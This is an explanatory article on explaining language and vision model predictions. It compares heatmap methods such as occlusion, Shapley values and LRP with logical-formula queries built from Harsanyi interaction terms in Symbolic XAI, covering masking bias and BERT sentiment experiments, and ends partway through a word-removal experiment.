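# Explaining the predictions of language and vision models with logical formulas, and what domain knowledge adds for users

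## What does a heatmap tell a user, and what does it leave out?

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A neural network computes its output from its input using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from those numbers. The best-known kind of explanation in XAI is the heatmap, which gives each feature of the input (a word, a phrase, or a region of an image) one score and shows the scores as colours. Some researchers now also explain predictions with logical formulas, which can state how features combine. Whether formulas are worth the extra effort depends on what heatmaps already show and what they leave out.

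A sentiment classifier, a model that sorts text into positive and negative, correctly rates the sentence "That was not bad" as positive. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024) made a heatmap for this prediction, and it highlighted "not" and "bad". They then measured how much each word contributes when the other is missing, and both contributions were low. Each word matters to this classifier almost only when the other is present. A heatmap can't show this because it has only one number per word. A reader who sees the two highlighted words and thinks of negation is supplying that rule from their own knowledge of English.

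### The score behind the colours

To predict a class, a classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A high logit means strong evidence for the class, and a negative one means weak or contrary evidence. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 0 gives each class a probability of 50%, and each additional point multiplies the odds of the class with the higher logit by about 2.7. That class has a probability of 73% at a gap of 1, 95% at a gap of 3, and 99.8% at a gap of 6. Language models that write text work the same way, with one logit for every word or word-piece in their vocabulary.

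Researchers usually explain the logit rather than the probability, perhaps because the probability can hide how much a word matters. If removing a word lowers the logit from 6 to 3, half the evidence is gone, but the probability falls by less than five percentage points.

### Three ways to make a heatmap

Occlusion is the simplest way to produce a heatmap. It removes one word, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. The drop is the word's relevance, meaning the share of the output score that the method credits to that word. For an image, the same procedure slides a blank patch across the picture. Removing a feature or replacing it with a neutral value is called masking. Occlusion needs one extra run of the model per feature, and it only compares the full input with the input missing one piece.

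Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are words. Start with everything masked, put the words back one at a time, and note how much the score changes as each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

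The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The values add up to the difference between the score for the full input and the score for the empty one. The amount of calculation grows with the number of sets, and four words have 16 subsets while twenty have over a million. According to Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), exact calculation stops being feasible at roughly twenty features. Above that, software estimates the values by sampling.

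Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit backwards through the network, layer by layer, without using masked copies of the input. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed in the forward pass. The resulting word scores add up to the logit, apart from what the network's constant terms absorb.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, multiply computed quantities together. A product has no natural proportional split, so any rule for dividing relevance between its factors is a convention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in detail. Older LRP rules treat one factor as a constant and send all the relevance to the other, while a newer variant, AttnLRP, gives each factor half.

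All methods in this family rely on conventions of this sort, and they matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every method for scoring features makes assumptions, and that a heatmap published without its assumptions is hard to interpret.

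Heatmaps are still used on language models. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied AttnLRP to the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. They asked which parts of the input had pushed the model towards the wrong word and away from the right one. Depending on the benchmark, they could identify a clear pair of wrong and right words in only 17 to 41 percent of the failures. The heatmaps gave useful clues for some of these failures but not others.

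### One score per word

The smallest model that shows the gap multiplies two features, so it scores 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Sarpong and Commey use it as their running example, and each feature's Shapley value is one half. Two other toy models serve as comparisons. One scores 1 when at least one feature is present, and the other adds half a point for each feature present.

| Toy model | Score with neither | Score with one | Score with both | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
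|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Needs either feature | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Adds the features up | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Three different ways of reaching a decision produce the same Shapley heatmap. Occlusion distinguishes them here, but only if the user compares the sum of the scores with the model's output. In the top row, the scores add up to 2, although the output is 1. In the middle row, occlusion marks both features as irrelevant, although they matter as a pair. With twenty words instead of two, a mismatch between the sum and the output shows that some words interact, but not which ones.

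Real sentences behave like the toy example. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" flips the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that give each word one score assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, which is odd for "fails". *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) includes a review in which most single words score negative, but "not" and "bad" together have a strong positive score that makes the prediction positive. A heatmap of that review would not show the reader why the prediction was positive.

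The same problem arises in fact-checking, where a model compares two texts. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a claim and a piece of evidence that both contain the name "Rodney". The match between the two names supports the claim, but highlighting each "Rodney" does not show that they match. Sun describes explanations that show such links by scoring pairs of words or pairs of phrases.

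These limits extend beyond any one algorithm. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that, in general, nobody can tell from individual Shapley values whether features reinforce or duplicate each other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace this limit to an assumption behind all heatmaps that the parts of an input contribute independently. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) When this assumption roughly holds, a heatmap leaves out little.

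On long inputs, Kang and colleagues could reconstruct model outputs up to 20 percent better with combinations of features than with scores for single features, so the single scores still achieved most of their method's performance. But a user may care about the part that single scores miss. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a sentiment model has learned negation is asking about a combination of words. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) concludes that the network needs fixing if no interaction shows up between the negating word and the sentiment word.

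### And, or, not

Logical formulas can express how features combine. "A and B", written A ∧ B, is true when both features are present. "A or B", written A ∨ B, is true when at least one of them is present. "Not A", written ¬A, is true when A is absent.

The symbol ¬ is easy to confuse with the English word "not", which is a feature in these examples. The formula ¬not ∧ good means that the word "good" is present and the word "not" is absent. BIFOLD's *Towards understanding the logical reasoning of AI models*, a plain-language account from the Berlin institute behind the work of Schnake's team, applies this formula to the phrase "not very good", which a classifier rates negative. "Good" without "not" counts against the negative rating, while the two words together count towards it.

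We can write every possible relation between features using only "and" and "not". We first list the combinations of present and absent features for which the relation holds. We write each combination as a chain of "and"s, with ¬ before each absent feature, and join the chains with "or". We then replace each "or", since A ∨ B is equivalent to ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B), which means that A and B are not both absent. For example, "exactly one of A and B" starts as (A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B) and becomes ¬(¬(A ∧ ¬B) ∧ ¬(¬A ∧ B)). A relation that never holds has no combinations to list, so we write it as A ∧ ¬A.

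If a formula uses only "and" and "or" and holds for some set of words, it still holds when more words are added. It therefore cannot express "bad, provided that 'not' is absent", which is what a user wants to know about "That was not bad". Schnake and colleagues point out that earlier methods assigned relevance to "and" and to "or"; their own method adds absence. With absence included, two features allow 16 different relations and three allow 256, so someone has to choose which formulas to examine, and a method has to compute how much of the prediction to attribute to each.

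### Faithful, or merely convincing

A formula that reads like a rule of grammar is appealing, which is a reason for some suspicion. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model does, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Researchers had often conflated the two.

A heatmap can be faithful to a model and still look wrong to a user. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes an image classifier from earlier work that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A heatmap that highlights the tag is faithful, but it looks like a malfunction. If the heatmap outlined the horse instead, it would look right but be false, and it would hide the classifier's reliance on the tag, which the developer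 needed to know about.

People cannot tell by looking at a heatmap whether it is accurate, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Researchers instead erase the tag and check whether the score for "horse" falls, then keep only the tag and check whether the score stays high. But a photograph with a hole in it may be unlike any image the model was trained on, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

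The same caution applies to "not bad". The formula is plausible because it agrees with English grammar, but the evidence for its faithfulness comes from measuring each word without the other.

Sun adds a separate quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals. Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to explain why utility cannot substitute for faithfulness. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, distrust the others and make better decisions, while learning nothing about how the model reasons. Plausibility and faithfulness can also conflict in real explanations. When Sun compared single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, the phrase pairs did best on most measures but showed a trade-off between passing the erasure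 test and matching what human annotators had marked.

### Two older routes to rules

Researchers wanted logical explanations before heatmaps of neural networks existed. Since the 1990s, they have extracted rules from neural networks by fitting a second, readable system that imitates the network. BIFOLD gives an example of the format: IF it is raining AND I want to go outside, THEN take an umbrella. Anchors, a more recent related method, explains one prediction at a time. Sarpong and Commey describe it as looking for a condition under which the model's output almost always stays the same.

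The usual measure of an imitation is fidelity, the rate at which the rules and the network agree. BIFOLD objects that agreement on decisions does not reveal how the network reaches them. If every horse photo in a collection carries the tag, the rule "IF it has a mane and hooves, THEN horse" could match the horse classifier on every picture and still misdescribe how it decides. Testing on horses without a tag would expose the error, so the objection matters most when the test inputs vary little. It also applies to some newer methods, which compute a formula only from masked inputs and the resulting outputs, without examining the network's internals.

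The other approach is to design a network that produces its own rules. Logic Explained Networks, which Gabriele Ciravegna and colleagues published in 2023, explain their predictions with logical formulas. Schnake and colleagues object that such explanations are tied to one particular architecture. These explanations don't help someone who already has a trained model of another kind, and a developer who wants them must commit to that architecture from the start. The design also doesn't guarantee that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. They cite attention weights, which researchers first took for a built-in explanation of language models and later came to doubt.

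Schnake's team tries to avoid both problems by attaching formulas to an existing network. This raises the questions of whether the formulas reveal anything true about the model that a heatmap misses, and whether they help people understand the model better.

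## How can a logical formula be given a share of a prediction?

Schnake and colleagues published their method, Symbolic XAI, in the journal *Information Fusion* in 2025. To give a formula a number, the method splits the model's score into interaction terms, uses the formula to select some of those terms, and adds up the selected ones. For a text of two words, the whole calculation can be done by hand.

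A classifier that scores texts for positive sentiment might give the empty text 0, "not" −1, "good" +3 and "not good" −2. These numbers are made up, but a classifier that has learned negation should show a similar pattern.

### Splitting the score into interaction terms

If the two words contributed independently, "not good" would score −1 + 3 = +2, but it scores −2. The difference of −4, called the pair's interaction term, appears only when both words are present, so it belongs to the pair rather than to either word alone.

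Every set of features has such a term. As in the Shapley formula, let v(S) be the score when only the features in S are present. The interaction term μ(L) of a set L is the part of v(L) that the terms of its smaller subsets leave unexplained. Solving for it gives

μ(L) = Σ over S ⊆ L of (−1)^(|L| − |S|) × v(S)

The sum runs over all subsets of L, including the empty set and L itself. It adds a subset's score if the subset lacks an even number of L's members and subtracts the score if it lacks an odd number. The economist John Harsanyi brought these quantities into game theory in the late 1950s, and many papers call them Harsanyi dividends.

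| Words present | Score | Calculation | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 − 0 | −1 |
| good | +3 | 3 − 0 | +3 |
| not, good | −2 | −2 − (−1) − 3 + 0 | −4 |

Adding up the terms of a set and all its subsets gives back the score of that set: 0 − 1 + 3 − 4 = −2. The split therefore loses nothing and adds nothing. It replaces four scores with four terms that carry the same information in a more convenient form. (Chemists split the energy of a molecule in much the same way and call it a many-body expansion.)

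Interaction terms separate the three toy models that had identical Shapley heatmaps. The model that needs both features has a pair term of +1 and 0 for each single feature. The model that needs either feature has +1 for each and −1 for the pair, so the score doesn't count the same evidence twice. The model that adds the features has a pair term of 0.

### Getting the terms from inside the network

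The Harsanyi formula needs only the model's outputs on masked inputs. Schnake and colleagues also show how to estimate the terms with LRP, without masking.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word at every layer, and its attention mechanism moves information from one word's position to another's. A walk is one possible route for that information, with one position at the input and one after each layer up to the output. LRP divides relevance between positions at each layer. The relevance of a walk is the output score multiplied by all the fractions along that walk.

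Schnake and colleagues calculate the interaction term for a set of words by adding up the relevance of all walks that visit every word in the set and no others. With two words, "not" and "good", and two layers, there are eight walks. One stays on "not", one stays on "good", and the other six visit both words, so their relevance is added to the pair's interaction term.

The number of walks grows very fast. Ten words and twelve layers give ten trillion, but a program doesn't have to list them all. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) explain in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network* that relevance multiplies along a walk just as probabilities multiply along a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. One backward pass can therefore add up the relevance of all the walks that stay inside a chosen set of words.

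A lemma connects the two routes. Suppose that, for every set S, the walks that stay inside S add up to v(S), the model's score when given only S. Then the walk totals are exactly the Harsanyi terms. Only one list of terms can satisfy all these sums, because the sums for the smallest sets determine their terms, which then determine the terms of the pairs, and so on up to the largest set.

The supposition holds if LRP preserves the total score on every masked input and if a walk's relevance depends only on the words it visits. The second condition is doubtful because, in a nonlinear network, removing "very" from "not very good" can change the internal values that determine how much relevance flows between "not" and "good". Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that the condition isn't strictly true for nonlinear networks, which include all the networks people would want to explain this way. In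 these networks, the walk totals approximate the interaction terms.

### A query is a filter

A query is a formula over features, such as good ∧ ¬not. Symbolic XAI treats it as a filter that lets some feature sets through and blocks the rest. The filter works by these rules:

| Query | A feature set passes if it contains |
|---|---|
| S | at least one member of S |
| ¬S | no member of S |
| S ∧ T | at least one member of S and at least one member of T |

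Under the first rule, Symbolic XAI treats "S is present" as true when at least one member of S is present. This makes sense for images, where a horse may cover forty patches and a term that involves only three of them still relates to the horse. A user who wants to require every member can join them with ∧.

The relevance A of a query is the sum of the terms that pass it. In the example, only the set {good} passes good ∧ ¬not, so A(good ∧ ¬not) = +3. Only the set {not, good} passes not ∧ good, so A(not ∧ good) = −4. "Good" counts strongly in favour of a positive rating when "not" is absent, and the combination of the two words counts even more strongly against it.

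Some queries reduce to a single run of the model. The sets that pass ¬S are exactly the subsets of everything outside S, and their terms add up to the score of the input without S:

A(¬S) = v(everything except S)

The query S ∧ ¬rest, where "rest" means all features outside S, lets through the non-empty subsets of S. Their terms add up to v(S) minus the score of the empty input. Schnake and colleagues assume that the empty input scores zero, which leaves

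A(S ∧ ¬rest) = v(S)

The relevance of a feature's absence is the score that remains without the feature, not the effect of removing it. In the example, A(¬not) is +3, but deleting "not" changes the score by +5, from −2 to +3. The feature must also be present in the input. If a review reads simply "good", no query can give relevance to the absence of "not".

Queries that join two groups with ∧ need four runs. Xiong and colleagues write out the walk version of this rule, and in terms of scores it is

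A(S ∧ T) = v(all) − v(all except S) − v(all except T) + v(all except S and T)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag gives the full photograph a score of 6 for "horse", 1 without the tag, 5 without the animal, and 0 without either. Then A(horse ∧ tag) = 6 − 1 − 5 + 0 = 0, so the horse and the tag don't interact. A(tag ∧ ¬horse) is 5 − 0 = 5 and A(horse ∧ ¬tag) is 1 − 0 = 1. The tag adds 5 of the 6 points, and it adds the same amount whether or not the horse is present.

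A user who already has a question can therefore answer it with few runs of the model. Four runs are enough for a pair of words in a review of any length, and each further group joined by ∧ at most doubles that number. The number of runs becomes very large only when nobody knows which question to ask.

In a longer text, A(not ∧ good) includes the interaction term of the pair and every other term that involves both words, such as the one for "not", "good" and "very" together. A two-word text has no other such terms, so A(not ∧ good) equals the pair's interaction term.

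### Two heatmaps with opposite signs

So far every term has had weight 1, which makes the relevance of a single word its occlusion score. Schnake and colleagues also allow other weights. If each term has weight 1/|L|, the members of a set L split its term equally, and the relevance of a single word is its Shapley value. Both scores are familiar from heatmaps.

| Query | Terms that pass | Occlusion weights | Shapley weights |
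|---|---|---|---|
| good | +3, −4 | −1 | +1 |
| not | −1, −4 | −5 | −3 |
| good ∧ ¬not | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| not ∧ ¬good | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| not ∧ good | −4 | −4 | −2 |

One heatmap colours "good" as evidence against a positive rating and the other colours it as evidence for one. Both calculations are correct. Occlusion compares "not good" with "not", and adding "good" to "not" lowers the score by 1. The Shapley value averages over both orders in which the two words can be added: "good" raises the score by 3 if it comes first and lowers it by 1 if it comes second, for an average of +1. Two developers who each saw only one of the heatmaps would reach opposite conclusions about whether "good" helps.

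The queries avoid this by keeping the two situations separate, but their results still depend partly on conventions. For example, the relevance of not ∧ good is −4 with one set of weights and −2 with the other.

The last three queries in the table cover every way in which at least one word can be present, and they don't overlap, so their relevances ought to add up to the model's score of −2. They do with occlusion weights but add up to 0 with Shapley weights, which is a reason to prefer occlusion weights for formulas. For single words, the Shapley values add up to the model's score (+1 and −3 make −2), while the occlusion scores add up to −6. A tool that shows a Shapley heatmap next to a list of formulas should therefore label the weights used for each, or the numbers will look inconsistent.

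### Searching for the best formula

Users often have no formula in mind, so Schnake and colleagues search for one. For each candidate query, they make a list with a one for every feature set that satisfies the query and a zero for every set that doesn't. They then pick the query whose list correlates best with the sets' interaction terms, so sets with high terms tend to satisfy the chosen query and sets with low terms tend not to.

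The terms for "not", "good" and the pair are −1, +3 and −4. Over these three sets, the formula good ∧ ¬not has an ordinary correlation of 0.90 with the terms, while "good" alone has only 0.08. This makes sense because "good" alone is also true for the pair, whose term is −4.

The negative rating is more awkward to explain. Reversing the signs gives terms of +1, −3 and +4, and the single word "not" now scores highest, at 0.90. The formula not ∧ good, which most people would probably call the reason, comes second at 0.82. If we also count the empty set, with its term of 0, the formula comes first at 0.81 and the word second at 0.80. Schnake and colleagues use a weighted correlation, so their figures would differ from these. But such details can determine whether the search returns a single word, as a heatmap might, or a formula that combines words, and the user sees only the top result.

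The amount of computation is another problem, because a text of n words has 2^n feature sets, which is over a billion for thirty words. Schnake and colleagues compute terms only for sets of up to four features, which leaves about 32,000 for thirty words. Their search therefore cannot detect an interaction among five or more words.

Schnake and colleagues also restrict the queries in their experiments on text. A query may combine only groups of consecutive words, use each word at most once and contain at most two "and"s. This allows "A without B" and "A with B but without C", but rules out "exactly one of A and B", because writing that with "and" and "not" takes each word twice. So although the query language can express any relation between features, the search covers a small part of it. They leave the problem of complexity to future work.

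The limit of four features may do less harm than it seems to, because Kang and colleagues found that most of the interactions behind language models' outputs involve fewer than five features, and that few interactions matter. Their method, SPEX, relies on this sparsity, as do researchers who fit sparse AND–OR models to legal judgments. SPEX chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy lines, and decodes the important interactions from the model's responses. It needs tens of thousands of model runs for a thousand features, but earlier methods for interactions could handle only about twenty features.

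SPEX computes Fourier coefficients rather than Harsanyi terms. Each coefficient compares the average score over masks that keep an even number of some chosen features with the average over masks that keep an odd number. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs fewer runs, includes a formula for converting these coefficients into Harsanyi terms. In principle, a user could find the important interactions with SPEX, convert them and query the result. But the conversion multiplies by 2 for every feature in the set, so for a set of four features it magnifies any error sixteenfold.

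### What masking does to the terms

The Harsanyi formula is only as reliable as the scores it uses, and many of those scores come from inputs unlike those the model was trained on. For example, computing the interaction term of two words in a thirty-word review requires the model's scores for the review with 28, 29 and all 30 words missing.

Masking parts of an image can badly mislead a model. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that an image classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out irrelevant parts and left the tumour visible, the label changed to "healthy". Such errors favour one class, so they don't cancel out over many images. The authors call this missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. The bias persisted when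 they avoided masking the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be, and in their experience it grows with the share of the input that is missing.

This kind of error could produce a formula that is convincing but false. If the tumour region scores low whenever the surrounding tissue is black, the query tumour ∧ surroundings may get a high relevance. A doctor could take that as a clinical insight into how the model weighs a tumour against its surroundings, even though the model was only reacting to the black patches.

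The assumption that an empty input scores zero affects how much each word contributes. Suppose the classifier gives a blank text −1 instead of 0, perhaps because it saw more negative reviews than positive ones, and the other three scores stay the same. The terms for "not", "good" and the pair become 0, +4 and −5, so "not" now seems to do nothing on its own. If we subtract the blank score from all the others, the terms again add up to the scores, but they stay at 0, +4 and −5.

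Random errors also add up. The term for a set of k features combines 2^k scores. If the scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the term's typical error is four times that size for four features and 32 times for ten. Kang and colleagues think this amplification is why an earlier algorithm that searched for Harsanyi terms directly failed in practice, and they chose Fourier coefficients to avoid it.

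How much masking a query requires depends on its form. Under the four-run rule, A(not ∧ good) needs only fairly light masking, since it compares the full review with versions that lack one or two words. The query S ∧ ¬rest masks everything except S. The automatic search also depends on heavy masking if it uses the Harsanyi formula, because it needs the term for each small set separately.

#### Repairs

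Much depends on how the "missing" parts of an image are removed. Vision transformers process an image as a series of patches, so a program can drop some patches instead of painting them black. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked images that such models still classify correctly when the masked patches are dropped. ResNet-50, an older type of network, has to process the whole rectangle, and it mistakes the same images for other plausible things. Using a vision transformer only helps if the person making the explanation drops the patches. The classifier in the brain scan example was a vision transformer, but Sridhar and colleagues gave it black patches.

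For text, Schnake and colleagues leave the missing words out, Kang and colleagues replace them with a mask token, and Sridhar and colleagues replace them with the string "UNKWORDS". Leaving words out works well for "not good", because each remaining word is a text that somebody might write. But in "Her acting never fails to impress", dropping "never" gives a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, and dropping "acting" and "to" gives nonsense. The three conventions can produce different scores and therefore different terms in the formula, so anyone publishing a formula should state which one they used.

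Other repairs address the bias that masked inputs cause. Some researchers fill the gaps with realistic content, which can introduce new errors. Others retrain the model on masked inputs, which takes a lot of compute and changes the model they set out to explain. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which needs less compute and leaves the model unchanged. It applies a linear correction to the model's logits, fitted so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the clean one. They tested it on medical images, medical questions and tables of patient data, using a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B and a model built from decision trees. The correction consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as the repairs that need more compute. On brain scans, it also improved the feature rankings from two common heatmap methods.

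They did not test the correction on interaction terms, where it may be unreliable. It works best with a separate version for each share of missing features. The Harsanyi formula adds and subtracts scores from inputs with different shares missing, so any mismatch between the versions would show up as an interaction. The fitting target is also questionable here, because the procedure treats every change in the prediction as an error to reduce, even though removing "not" from "not good" ought to change the prediction. A linear correction has no information about which word is missing, so it can't undo that particular change, but it may shrink real effects along with false ones.

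### How well do walks approximate interactions?

LRP walks avoid these problems of masking, but they are approximate because LRP treats each layer as if it were linear near the given input.

Xiong and colleagues measured how good this approximation is for groups of units inside image networks. They removed each group separately, then both together, and combined the scores by the same rule that gives A(S ∧ T) to measure how much the network's output depended on the interaction between the two groups. They then checked how well the relevance of the walks through both groups correlated with this measure. They did this for a small classifier of handwritten digits and for VGG16, a much larger network for photographs.

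| Groups of units | Walk relevance | Sum of separate LRP scores | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two layers | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Digits, three layers | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Photographs, channels | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Photographs, clusters | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Walks did best in every row, and in the first row they came close to the real interactions. In the other rows, correlations of 0.40 to 0.53 account for only 16 to 28 percent of the variation. For clusters of units in VGG16, walks were barely better than methods that ignore interactions. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since removing units also puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. These results are for units in image networks, and text transformers could do better or worse. Still, the results give little reason to treat walk totals as exact in a deep network.

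In the same work, Xiong and colleagues give a cleaner definition of relevance, which they call the normalized relevance measure. Under this measure, the fractions that a unit passes back to the previous layer add up to 1, and the relevance at the output also adds up to 1. The total relevance of all walks is therefore 1. Relevance follows the laws of probability, except that it can be negative.

Symbolic XAI can be described directly in these terms. The relevance of ¬S is the relevance of all walks that never touch S, and the relevance of S is 1 minus that. The relevance of S ∧ T is the relevance of the walks that touch both, which we can calculate with the four-run rule, using 1 in place of the full score.

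For "not good", we use the negative rating because the method requires a positive total. The terms are +1, −3 and +4, so the total is +2. If the walks matched the terms exactly, dividing by the total would give not ∧ good a relevance of 2 and good ∧ ¬not a relevance of −1.5. The share of not ∧ good would then be 200 percent, and the other terms would bring the sum back to 100 percent. Users who are shown these percentages are likely to question them. A prediction with a total close to zero would produce even more extreme percentages.

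For most LRP rules, the fractions already add up to about 1, and the new measure changes little except the scale. It matters when the fractions add up to something else, such as 1.5 for the rule that Xiong and colleagues applied to a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time. They trained the network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. Without normalisation, relevance grew with every step backwards and was concentrated on the earliest inputs, which did not affect the answer. With normalisation, step 80 received the most relevance.

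### A relevant formula is not yet a rule

BIFOLD says Symbolic XAI let the team extract rules that "closely match how the AI actually makes decisions", rather than only imitate its behaviour. The mathematics behind this claim does not support one so strong.

Every model has interaction terms, because the Harsanyi formula works on any table of scores, including random ones. Finding that a logical formula has some relevance is therefore not evidence that the model reasons logically. The terms also depend only on the table. One classifier could multiply a number for "not" by a number for "good", and another could look up each phrase in a stored list. If both give the four scores in the example, they get the same terms and the same relevance for every query. Computing the terms by masking therefore describes the model's behaviour, much like the imitation methods that BIFOLD criticises.

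The LRP approach uses the network's internal computation, which gives BIFOLD's claim some support. But it approximates that computation linearly, and it measures how much relevance passes between words without showing what the network does with them. A large total for walks between "not" and "good" could arise whether the network applies negation or has merely memorised the phrase.

The sign of a relevance can also mislead. Suppose a classifier gives "great" +3 and "superb" +3 but caps the total score at 4. The two words together score 4, so the interaction term is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, and great ∧ superb gets a negative relevance. The term is negative because the second word adds only 1 once the first is present, but a user could conclude that the combination lowers the score. The toy model that needs either feature has a negative pair term for the same reason.

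Finally, a query concerns one input. If A(not ∧ good) = −4 in one review, we can't infer its value in the next review, let alone the value for "not" and "excellent". A rule would have to hold across many texts, including texts not used to find it.

The identities for ¬S and S ∧ ¬rest allow a smaller test on a single text. Schnake and colleagues used them to predict how the score changes as words are removed or added. The prediction always succeeds if the terms come from masking, because A(¬S) is then by definition the score without S. It can fail if the terms come from LRP walks, so a good result in that case shows that the walks reflect something about how the model responds.

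## What did formulas reveal about a sentiment classifier that heatmaps did not?

Schnake and colleagues ran three experiments on text. They compared formula scores with people's judgements of phrases, removed words from texts to see how well the scores predicted the effect, and searched for the best formula in sentences of the form "A but B". All three used BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole text at once and isn't built to write text. Developers usually adapt it to a task such as sentiment classification by training it further on labelled examples. It is far smaller than today's language models.

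### Phrases alone and phrases in context

The first experiment used two collections of film reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank splits sentences from reviews into nested phrases, from single words up to the whole sentence. According to the dataset and model hosting site Hugging Face, it contains 11,855 sentences and 215,154 different phrases, and three people rated each phrase. They saw each phrase without the sentence around it. For the other collection, Movie Reviews, people read whole reviews and marked the passages, called rationales, that supported the verdict.

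For a phrase S, Schnake and colleagues compared the relevance of two queries with the human judgements. The query S ∧ ¬rest matched the treebank ratings better, and the query S matched the rationales better. (An appendix to their paper swaps the two descriptions, apparently by mistake, since only the version in the main text fits how people labelled the data.)

The result makes sense because the relevance of S ∧ ¬rest is the classifier's score for the phrase alone, and the treebank raters also judged phrases on their own. With occlusion weights, the relevance of S is the phrase's occlusion score, which is closer to what someone marking a rationale has in mind. For example, a person who sees only "good" will call it positive, but a person justifying a negative verdict after reading "not good" may well mark both words.

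An occlusion heatmap measures the effect of a phrase in its context, so a researcher who checks it against the treebank ratings will count some correct scores as errors, because the ratings measure something different. With queries, the researcher has to choose explicitly what to measure. But the experiment needed very little logic to show this, since one query takes a single run of the model and the other takes two. It also measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

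BERT's scores for isolated phrases may agree with the treebank ratings simply because BERT learned from them. Most developers get the treebank through GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks. *GLUE* (2018) describes its version, SST-2, as using "only sentence-level labels". However, PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.sst2* lists 67,349 training examples for SST-2, and the whole treebank has only 11,855 sentences, so at least four fifths of the training examples must be phrases. In one copy on Hugging Face, they include "of saucy", labeled "positive".

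Schnake and colleagues used TextAttack's *bert-base-uncased-SST-2* classifier, which comes without a description of its training data. A related model from TextAttack, a toolkit for testing language models, is documented as having been trained on GLUE data, and this one probably was too. If so, comparing its scores for isolated phrases with the treebank ratings comes close to measuring how well it learned its training task, even if the phrases in the experiment came from sentences outside the training file.

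The training data also affect whether we can say a model learned a rule on its own. BIFOLD reports that in the team's tests on text, images and molecules, AI systems often learned reliable rules on their own, "even without being trained to follow them". This is true of BERT in the sense that nobody gave it a rule for negation. But training a classifier on examples that label "good" one way and "not good" the other comes close to teaching it negation.

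*Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) compares a BERT trained on the treebank's 8,544 training sentences with one trained on 155,019 labelled phrases. The phrase-trained model was slightly more accurate on the treebank, at 55.1 percent against 53.0. On a set of especially difficult sentences, it did much better with negation and with words that strengthen or weaken a sentiment, but worse with irony. A formula for negation found in a phrase-trained BERT might therefore look quite different in one trained only on whole sentences.

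### Removing words one at a time

The second experiment tested faithfulness. Schnake and colleagues removed words from a text one at a time, in the order each explanation method suggested, and recorded the classifier's score after each removal. If a method finds the words that keep the score high, removing them should make the score fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. They compared Symbolic XAI with two heatmap methods, LRP and PredDiff. PredDiff is related to occlusion and scores a word by how much the prediction changes without it.

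| Texts | Symbolic XAI | LRP | PredDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 sentences | −0.39 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 97 movie reviews | −5.42 | −4.78 | −4.52 |

The table gives the area when the aim is to lower the score, so a smaller area is better. Symbolic XAI had the smallest area on both sets of texts, 0.53 and 0.64 below LRP and somewhat further below PredDiff.

The comparison was uneven, though. The heatmap methods ranked the words only once, on the full text, while Symbolic XAI rescored its queries at every step to account for the words already removed.

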